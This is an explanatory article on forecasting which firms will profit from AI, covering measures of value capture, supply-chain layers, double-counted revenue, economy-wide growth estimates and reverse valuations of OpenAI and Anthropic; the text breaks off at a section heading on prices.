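# Forecasting Which Firms Will Profit from AI

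## What it means for a firm to capture value from AI

A firm captures value from artificial intelligence (AI) when it keeps part of the economic gains from AI as profit. Companies sell AI as chatbots, as tools that write software, and as models that other firms build into their own products, and they are investing heavily in it. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital goods in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. People who agree that AI will bring great economic gains still disagree about who will keep them: users, the companies that build AI models, the suppliers of chips and computing capacity, or established firms in other industries. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they use at least six different measures of value capture, which can move in opposite directions.

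### Six measures

*Value created*, which economists also call total surplus, is the total benefit of AI to everyone, minus the cost of producing it. *Value-Based Business Strategy*, a 1996 paper by Brandenburger and Stuart, gives an exact definition. It treats a firm, its suppliers and its buyers as players in one bargaining game. The value created is the most the buyer would pay minus the least the suppliers would accept, and this is the amount that all of them can divide among themselves.

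*Consumer surplus* is the part of that value which buyers, whether people or companies, keep because they pay less than the product is worth to them. *Revenue* is what a firm receives from its customers over some period. *Gross profit* is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering what the firm sold, which for a company that runs AI models is mostly computing. *Economic profit* is profit beyond the normal return on the capital invested and the risk taken. It is the measure that matters for value capture, because a firm that earns only what its investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk has captured no value. *Market value* is the price investors put on the whole firm, based on their current guess about all its future profits.

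A price cut can reduce a seller's revenue without changing the value its service creates. Suppose a customer would pay up to 300 dollars for a service and gets it for 100. If a rival forces the price down to 50, the service is as useful as before, so the value created is unchanged, but the seller's revenue halves and the buyer's surplus rises from 200 to 250. Something similar has been happening with language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for them fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would become far more useful was right, but could not have worked out the sellers' income from that, because it depended on how much more people would buy at the lower price.

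Anthropic's figures show how much the measures can differ within one firm. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which draws on the company's IPO prospectus, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an accounting loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, a non-cash charge. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and a few other items, Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, in November, according to *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (Gulf News, 2026). None of these figures is economic profit, because none is calculated after subtracting the return Anthropic's investors could have earned elsewhere.

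### The layers and who works in them

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Each stage of the chain is a *layer*, and the layers are chips, cloud computing, models, applications, and the firms that use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes what companies do in most of these layers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea manufacture them, and companies such as Dell assemble them into servers. Cloud companies buy the servers, house them in data centres and rent out the computing, often by the hour for each chip. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world's cloud market.

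*AI developers* such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the leading models, mostly on rented computing. They charge other firms by the amount of text a model processes. Application firms turn models into finished products, typically sold as a monthly subscription per user. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, while others pay to use models they didn't build. The last layer is everyone who uses these products, from hospitals to car makers.

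Analysts divide the AI supply chain into different layers. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) uses three: infrastructure, models and applications. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, uses five, including a separate layer for data tools. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, groups models with applications and adds a group for energy, according to an August 2026 article in Fortune. The meaning of a forecast that "the model layer" will take a certain share therefore depends on which division the forecaster uses.

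Many of the largest firms work in several layers. Frost and colleagues examined the annual filings of the big listed American AI companies and found that each worked in about two of their five layers in the early 2000s and in three to four by 2020–24. A company's market value covers the whole firm, so it doesn't show how much belongs to each layer. Company accounts are little help because, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, the big cloud companies do not publish separate revenue and profit for AI.

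A firm can capture value from AI in several ways that are hard to separate, as Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers. When one of those customers buys Claude, Amazon can therefore benefit as a reseller, a supplier and a shareholder.

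### One purchase, from the customer to the chip maker

A customer pays 100 dollars for an AI service that is worth 300 dollars to them. The application firm that sells the service pays 40 of those dollars to an AI developer to use a model. The developer pays 20 of its 40 dollars to a cloud company, which pays 8 of its 20 to a chip maker. For simplicity, assume that none of these firms has any other costs.

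| | Revenue | Paid to the next firm | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| AI developer | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Cloud company | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Chip maker | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 168 | 68 | 100 |

The revenues add up to 168 dollars, although the customer spent only 100. The gross profits add up to exactly 100. The customer keeps the remaining 200 of the 300 as consumer surplus.

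Real firms also have other costs, which can exceed their gross profit. If the developer spends 17 dollars per sale on research staff and training its next model, and its investors need 5 dollars as a normal return, its gross profit is still 20 dollars, but its operating profit is 3 dollars and its economic profit is minus 2 dollars. The value created also falls, from 300 to 278 dollars, because those 22 dollars are real costs. In this version, the AI developer is essential to a very valuable service and may have growing sales, but it captures none of the value.

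Whether the developer could keep its 20 dollars depends on the competition. Brandenburger and Stuart define a firm's *added value* as the value that everyone creates together minus what the others could create without that firm. Under certain conditions, this is the most the firm can capture. In the version without extra costs, suppose a rival's model costs the same to run but would make the service worth 290 dollars instead of 300. The developer's added value is then 10 dollars, even if AI models in general are indispensable, and the application firm can use the rival's offer to bargain the price down.

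The example's split is invented, and the current one looks quite different. Economist Brad DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. After each layer had paid the one below it, application firms had $2.5 billion, model developers $5 billion and data centre operators $22.5 billion. By this estimate, application firms were left with about 8% of what customers spent, compared with 60% for the firm in the example.

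### Why "AI revenue" counts the same dollar twice

Adding up the revenues of firms in different layers gives $168 rather than the $100 the customer paid, because it counts some of the money more than once. The chip maker's $8 is part of the cloud company's $20, which is part of the developer's $40, which is part of the customer's $100.

*The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) adds up the relevant revenue lines of 58 listed American companies to get $1.354 trillion of "AI-exposed revenue" for 2026. The companies include Nvidia, which sells chips; Dell, which sells servers containing those chips; and cloud companies that buy the servers and rent them out. Otto doesn't describe subtracting what the companies sell to one another, so the total is far too high as a measure of what the world spends on AI. It may still help an investor see which companies are exposed to AI and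 how fast their sales are growing.

The overlap between firms' AI revenues can be large. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, by the independent analyst Dubach (2026), puts the yearly AI revenue of four makers of servers and networking equipment at about $77 billion. Subtracting the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had already counted as sales leaves about $11 billion. The cloud company CoreWeave got 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity to its own customers. The overlap can also occur within one firm. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's cloud division mostly uses computing that Nvidia sells and then rents back.

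Resale also distorts comparisons between direct competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company. Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. On some such sales, OpenAI books only the part it keeps. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the sale. In September, Anthropic was reporting a *run rate* above $65 billion and OpenAI one above $40 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. A person who knew Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6–10%, so the difference in accounting does not explain most of the gap.

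There are two ways to avoid the double counting, and in the example both give 100. One is to add up gross profits. The other is to count only what final customers spend on AI software and services in a year, which is called the *spending pool*. Statisticians who measure a country's output face the same problem but treat business purchases differently. As Carpinelli and colleagues explain, a person's ChatGPT subscription enters GDP directly, while a car maker's subscription is an input whose cost is already in the price of the cars. The spending pool includes both subscriptions, because the car maker is the last buyer of the AI itself.

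In the example, the cloud company buys 8 dollars' worth of chips for each sale, but real cloud companies buy chips years ahead of the revenue and pay for them out of other profits and debt. DeLong compares the $30 billion that customers paid for generative AI in one quarter with the $81.6 billion that Nvidia received for its chips. The second figure is 272% of the first, but this isn't Nvidia's share of customers' spending, because it compares current investment with current sales.

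### Numerator, denominator and date

Back in the example, there are at least six ways to state the AI developer's share, all of them arithmetically correct.

| AI developer's share | of value created (300) | of customers' spending (100) | of all revenues added up (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue (40) | 13% | 40% | 24% |
| By gross profit (20) | 6.7% | 20% | 12% |

When the developer's other costs are included, its share of the value measured by economic profit is negative. Two forecasters could agree on every dollar amount in the chain, yet one could predict that AI developers will take 40% and the other that they will take less than 7%. A claim about value capture therefore needs to specify a numerator (which firm's revenue or profit) and a denominator (the total it is divided by).

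The larger disagreements are over the denominator, because people mean different things by the AI market. Dubach compares four estimates for 2025. The lowest, $37 billion, is spending on generative AI as found in a survey of American companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The highest, $1.478 trillion, is from the research firm Gartner and includes the full price of devices with AI features, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. A company with $20 billion of revenue has more than half of Menlo's market but little more than 1% of Gartner's. Neither estimate measures value created, which also includes consumer surplus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives one estimate of that surplus, $172 billion a year for American users of generative AI alone.

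The date matters because revenue and costs change so fast that a forecast for "the next few years" could be right about one quarter and wrong about the next. Exponential View, which removes double counting, found that AI companies had taken in $110 billion over twelve months while running at a yearly rate of $175 billion, according to The AI Daily Brief. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

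### Four views of who will keep the value

The main camps of forecasters expect the 300 dollars to be divided differently. Some think that users and consumers will keep most of the value. They expect developers to match one another's models and prices to fall towards cost, so that the customer's 200 grows and the 100 that the firms share shrinks. Others expect a large share to go to the *leading platforms*, the few companies whose models, clouds or applications handle most AI use. As customers come to depend on them, these companies could raise their prices or take over the application firm's business and its 60. A third camp argues that every developer has to buy chips and computing capacity, whoever wins, so the 12 and the 8 that go to the suppliers are the safest shares and may become the largest. The last camp expects established firms in other industries to benefit. A bank or a drug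 company that buys AI already has much of what a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as customers, data and licences, which economists call *complementary assets*. It might keep its 200 as profit, where a firm with closer competitors would have to pass the gain on in lower prices. These views are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest, because chip makers could earn the most while computing is scarce and users could gain the most once it is plentiful.

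## How much value AI might create in the next ten years

Forecasters disagree about how much value AI will create, as well as how it will be divided. Their forecasts of what AI will add to American output over ten years run from about 1% to more than 100%. Nobody can observe the value created across a whole economy, so forecasters estimate one of two proxies. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) measures how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP comes closer to value created, because a country can also raise its GDP by building more data centres, which cost money.

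### Counting tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. Under Hulten's theorem, the gain in productivity equals the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

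Acemoglu first released the calculation in 2024. Tasks that AI could speed up account for about 20% of the economy. Based on a study of image-recognition systems, he assumes that only 23% of these would be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with workers, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27% on the tasks it helped with. Labour is a little over half the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over the ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

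Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed since. In June 2026, according to Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026), he expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks over ten years, raising TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1–1.5%. GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper tasks give firms a reason to invest. In October 2026, in posts that the economist Joshua Gans collected and answered in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but argued that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

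Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and got much larger answers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel released the same year. Aghion and Bunel estimated a gain of 0.5–1.3 percentage points a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is seven to nineteen times Acemoglu's figure.

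The assumed speed-up makes a large difference to the estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of an estimate that Anthropic published in January 2026, based on how people use its Claude models. Both estimates cover 18–20% of the wage bill. In the experiments Acemoglu uses, from 2022 and 2023, people with AI worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. In Claude conversations from late 2025, the speed-up was 9 to 12 times. Anthropic also drops the 23% filter, reasoning that people wouldn't use AI for a task if it weren't worth the cost. Its estimate is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments.

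Acemoglu's figure is probably too low because its inputs describe models that are now more than three years old. Anthropic's inputs come from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably because it does them well, so they may overstate the gain on the rest of the work in those jobs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

Adoption takes time, which lowers the estimates further. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with a timeline based on how quickly earlier technologies spread. According to Karger and colleagues, it projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075.

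The task formula also leaves out any new products and methods that would come from AI speeding up research. It counts only savings on work that people already do, so changing its inputs can't fix this. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from automation to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### Goldman Sachs's higher estimate

In a 2023 forecast (dated by Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*), Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could eventually automate about 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies, five times Acemoglu's share. They also expected workers to spend some of the time they saved on new tasks, which would add output beyond the cost savings. They calculated that if firms adopted AI widely over ten years, US labour productivity would grow 1.5 percentage points faster each year. Output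 would end up about 15% higher, provided that investment kept pace and automation did not put workers permanently out of work.

Goldman added only 0.4 of those 1.5 points to its growth forecast for the United States by 2034. One reason was that ordinary growth forecasts already assume that technology will keep improving, and information technology had been the main source of productivity growth for 20 to 30 years, so adding the full 1.5 points would have counted some growth twice. The other was that productivity growth had been slowing, so some of AI's contribution would only make up for the decline.

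Goldman Sachs has since been cautious about AI's effect so far. In October 2025, its *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) put potential growth at 2.1% a year for 2025–29, with AI raising it in the early 2030s. In March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the bank's economists found no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy, but did find gains of about 30% in two areas of work. The bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, because much of the equipment is imported and adds to output in Taiwan and Korea.

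By October 2026, Goldman thought AI's boost to the American economy was near its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). The bank had originally forecast that measurable gains would start only in 2027. These views are hard to reconcile unless the current boost comes mostly from building data centres and the later one from using them.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

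Some people expect far more than Goldman does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. The economist Anton Korinek has built scenarios in which growth reaches 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Korinek's scenarios describe what could follow from very capable AI, and he doesn't date them as a forecaster would. The argument for explosive growth is that AI could automate research as well as production. Higher output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again.

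Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reply that even very rapid progress in AI takes a long time to show up in GDP. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

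### What economists and AI experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors surveyed a wider group of people from October 2025 to February 2026 (Karger et al.). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, so the answers may not represent their professions well, although the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region.

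The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–29, while the typical forecast from government agencies and private forecasters was 2.0%. But the economists were predicting little change, since growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years.

The researchers also described three possible levels of AI in 2030 and asked for a growth forecast under each.

| AI in 2030 | Example of what it can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
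|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | Almost all such jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Under rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2045–49, and the AI experts expected 5.3%. Even the AI experts' median is well below what Amodei has suggested. Economists explained their low forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also said that shortages of energy and chips could hold AI back, and that an ageing population and trade wars would slow growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific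 breakthroughs, which the task formula leaves out.

Karger and colleagues then split the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from each respondent's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. By this account, two economists who agree that machines will outperform people at most tasks in 2030 can still forecast very different growth.

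The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. The survey doesn't fully settle the matter, because each scenario covers a wide range. Two people who both imagined "rapid progress" may have had quite different AI systems in mind, and the method treats that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations describe similar systems. They also acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed historical growth figures, which may have pulled answers towards past growth rates, and that its scenarios may not have captured the views of the most optimistic people in the industry.

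Executives seem to expect AI to affect productivity sooner than economists do. In a survey by Nick Bloom and co-authors, 6,000 executives saw little impact from AI on productivity over the past three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three (summarized in Princeton, 2026).

### From growth rates to dollars

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2.0% ends up about 5% larger after ten years. US output was about $30 trillion in 2025, and 5% of that is $1.5 trillion a year. The gap is about $150 billion in the first year and reaches the full amount in the tenth.

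The same calculation makes the other estimates comparable. For forecasts that give only a growth rate, the table shows the gain over an economy growing 2.0% a year.

| Forecast | Date | Extra US output after ten years | Yearly amount, on output of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | June 2026 | 1–1.5% | $0.3–0.45 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | 1.5% | $0.45 trillion |
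| Median economist in the survey | October 2025 to February 2026 | 5% | $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, before its deductions | 2023 | about 15% | $4.5 trillion |
| Moll and Imas, 4–5% growth | September 2026 | 21–34% | $6–10 trillion |
| Amodei, 10% growth or more | February 2026 | over 110% | over $33 trillion |

We can't attribute all of the $1.5 trillion to AI. The 2.5% and 2.0% figures come from different forecasters, who may disagree about immigration or trade as well as about AI, and the 2.0% already includes some benefit from new technology. Productivity growth also sped up before AI could have had much effect. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, finds that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. AI investment was still small relative to the economy when the acceleration began, so he doubts that AI was the sole initial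 cause.

A cleaner comparison uses only the economists in the survey, who expected growth of 2.5% overall and 2.0% if AI progress is slow. The difference is again half a point, but it leaves out part of AI's contribution because even the slow scenario includes AI that can do a good deal of paid work.

Extra output is also larger than the value created, since part of it pays for the additional chips and buildings. Acemoglu estimates that GDP rises two or three times as much as total factor productivity (TFP).

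### What output misses

GDP counts what people pay, so it misses most of the benefit of a product that is free or very cheap. Official figures can also miss businesses' use of AI. In September 2025, Goldman's economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures (Lichtenberg 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*).

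The best available estimate of AI's value to consumers comes from asking people how much they would need to be paid to stop using it. In March 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for one sum, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve up to $500 is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, the figure that Stanford's AI Index reports. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025.

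The payment people ask for to give up AI measures consumer surplus directly. It is already net of what they pay for AI, because giving up a subscription also saves its price. *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen) puts total consumer surplus at $183 billion in its latest round, from July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The values behind this average vary widely. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts and on the researchers' cap, and a higher cap would have raised it. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the money is real. On the other hand, people may want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month.

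Even so, the number is large compared with the low forecasts of productivity gains. After ten years, Acemoglu's 0.55% gain in TFP would be worth about $165 billion a year at today's level of output. If the survey is roughly right, American consumers already get more value than that from chatbots. Adding the two amounts could count some value twice, because almost half of the respondents use AI for work, and some of what they value may already show up in their employers' output.

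Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue from generative AI in 2025. They conclude that consumers keep most of the gains, in line with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3% of the returns from earlier technologies. Their revenue figure is weak support for that conclusion because it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner made in July 2025, and revenue has grown quickly since. Exponential View estimates that customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, although that includes spending by businesses.

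### Why the total doesn't settle the division

None of the economy-wide estimates measures which firms will profit. Suppose a task costs a company $100 and AI can do it with $20 of computing. The task formula counts a saving of $80 whether competition forces the developer to charge $25 or a lack of rivals lets it charge $90.

The consumer survey has a similar limit. It asked people about giving up all AI tools at once, so the $124.50 is the value of having any AI tools at all. It did not measure the added value of a single developer's chatbot, which may be close to zero for people who would happily switch to another.

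However, how the value is divided can affect the total. At a price of $110, the company in the example would keep doing the task the old way, and the $80 saving would never happen. Acemoglu assumes that only 23% of the tasks within AI's reach are worth automating, and that share depends partly on prices. A developer with enough market power to keep prices high could therefore make the total smaller while increasing its own share.

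## How forecasts of a firm's share are made

Forecasters mostly use four methods to estimate how much of AI's total value a single firm will keep as profit. They multiply the size of the whole market by the fraction they expect the firm to capture, work backward from the firm's valuation, estimate profit from planned computing capacity, or assume the firm will keep the same fraction of value that innovators kept from earlier technologies. Each method depends on a few inputs that nobody can observe yet, and modest changes to those inputs can change the forecast enormously.

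### Multiplying down from a market total

The simplest method starts with the spending pool, the yearly total that final customers pay, and takes three fractions of it in turn:

yearly profit = spending pool × share reaching AI developers × one firm's share of that × the firm's profit margin

Suppose customers spend $2 trillion on AI in some future year. AI developers receive 10% of it, or $200 billion. One developer gets 30% of that, or $60 billion, and keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, or $15 billion a year. A more optimistic forecaster changes all four numbers and gets an annual profit of $1.6 trillion.

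| | Cautious | Optimistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending pool | $2 trillion | $10 trillion | 5 |
| Share reaching AI developers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| One firm's share of that | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Profit margin | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Yearly profit | $15 billion | $1.6 trillion | 107 |

The two forecasters differ by at most a factor of five on each input, but their answers differ by a factor of about a hundred because the ratios multiply.

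An error that large requires all four inputs to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each input's range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 80% range for profit then runs from about $44 billion to $550 billion, a factor of 12 instead of 107.

But the inputs are related. Strong competition would lower both a firm's share and its margin, which widens the range again. Other links narrow it. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, points out that a developer that sells finished work, not just access to its model, could receive more of what customers spend but would probably keep a smaller fraction of it as cash. High fees can also put customers off, so a firm may get a larger share of a smaller total.

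The size of the pool is hard to estimate. Peterson tries totals of $2 trillion, $5 trillion and $10 trillion for 2036, and for a rough comparison cites a Gartner forecast that the world will spend $1.038 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. Exponential View's figure is much lower, at $175 billion a year. From that starting point, spending would have to grow by about 28% a year to reach $2 trillion in 2036 and by 50% to reach $10 trillion.

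Estimates of the pool differ partly because forecasters define it differently, and the definition also affects the developers' share. If an accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns, a forecaster could count the full price of the returns or only what the firm pays for the AI. Counting the full price makes the pool larger and the developers' share of it smaller. A forecaster who combines a broad pool from one report with a developers' share from a study of a narrow pool will get far too high a figure.

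To get economic profit, forecasters also have to subtract what investors could have earned elsewhere. If they had put $200 billion into the cautious forecaster's firm and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, they would have given up $20 billion a year to earn $15 billion, an economic loss of $5 billion a year.

### Working back from a company's price

In an ordinary valuation, an analyst forecasts the cash a company will generate and uses the forecast to work out what the company is worth today. A reverse valuation starts from the company's price and solves for the revenue that would justify it. The method is appealing because people have staked money on that price.

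Peterson's version covers ten years and then all the years after. Free cash flow is what remains of revenue after operating costs, taxes and investment, and the cash margin is free cash flow as a fraction of revenue. Investors value later cash less than earlier cash, so the formula uses a discount rate to reduce each year's cash. This rate is the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking the risk. For example, $100 received in ten years is worth about $25 today at a rate of 15% and about $39 at 10%.

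In words, the price equals the discounted free cash flow of the next ten years plus the discounted value of all the free cash flow after that. In symbols:

```
λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ  +  q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]
```

The sum Σ runs over the years t = 1 to 10. These are the terms and the inputs in Peterson's main case:

- P is the company's price: $852 billion for OpenAI, from its March 2026 funding round, and $965 billion for Anthropic, from its May 2026 round.
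- λ is the fraction of that price which reflects the company's operations. Peterson sets it to 1.
- Rₜ is revenue in year t. It starts from a yearly rate of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows by the same percentage every year.
- R₁₀, revenue in year ten, is the unknown.
- mₜ is the cash margin, which rises in a straight line from −10% at the start to 25% in year ten.
- r is the discount rate, 15%.
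- g is the growth of cash flow after year ten, 2% a year.
- q is the fraction of the value after year ten that the calculation counts. It is also 1.

To justify its price, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, which means growth of 49% a year. On this path, the company has revenue of about $36 billion in the first year and $178 billion in the fifth, and it loses cash in the first two years. In year ten it generates $330 billion of free cash flow, worth $82 billion today. The cash flows from all ten years are worth about $211 billion today. The other $641 billion, three quarters of OpenAI's price, comes from cash that would arrive after 2036.

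Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion and growth of 41% a year, and 74% of its value comes after year ten. Together the two companies need $2.79 trillion, about 9% of current US GDP.

With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they need only $733 billion ($347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic). The gap is so wide because both changes raise the value of the cash generated after year ten. For each dollar of free cash flow in year ten, later cash is worth $1.94 today at a 15% discount rate and $4.92 at 10%. The higher margin produces 1.6 times as much cash from the same revenue. Peterson also varied the inputs separately.

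| Change to the main case | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| Final margin of 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| Both of these | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
| Cash losses in each of the first five years | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
| Half the value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |
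| Operations worth three quarters of the price | $0.98 trillion | $1.09 trillion |

Doubling current revenue lowers the revenue required in year ten by only 2–3%. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). The 2027 forecast is about twice the second-year revenue in Peterson's path. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it will need to grow by about 37% a year afterwards instead of 49%, but it will still need to reach more than a trillion dollars of revenue.

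Early losses matter somewhat more. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI was privately projecting a cash deficit of $278 billion over 2026–30, whereas in Peterson's main path the company generates a little cash over its first five years. Assuming losses of that size instead raises OpenAI's requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

The 40% margin looks hard to reach. Peterson compares it with two established companies, the software company ServiceNow, whose free cash flow was 34.5% of revenue, and the consulting firm Accenture, where it was 15.6%. Those figures drop to 19.7% and 12.6% after subtracting the value of the shares they gave employees as pay. Anthropic made $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), so computing took 58%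 of its revenue. At that ratio, a company with a 40% cash margin would have 2% of its revenue left for all other costs, including salaries, sales and taxes.

Anthropic's ratio was only 68 cents a year earlier and could improve further, but it has fallen since the second quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. So its margin would fall quickly if customers spent less than it expects. With a final margin of 15% and a discount rate of 15%, Peterson's combined requirement rises to $4.85 trillion.

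Setting the required revenue against a spending pool shows what it would mean for the rest of the industry.

| Spending pool in 2036 | Share needed at 15% discount rate, 25% margin | Share needed at 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

These percentages combine two inputs of the market-total method, the share of spending that reaches AI developers and the share of that money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If developers together received half of a $5 trillion pool, the two firms would need 112% of that half in the main case, which is impossible, and 29% in the optimistic case.

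Subscriptions alone would not produce the revenue OpenAI needs. Peterson imagines 200 million consumer subscribers, about four times the number OpenAI reported in February 2026, and 100 million business users, about eleven times the number. At list prices they would bring in $52.8 billion a year, which is 4% of the requirement in the main case and 15% in the optimistic one. The rest would have to come from customers who pay by usage or from sources other than selling model access, such as advertising.

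### Prices since the spring

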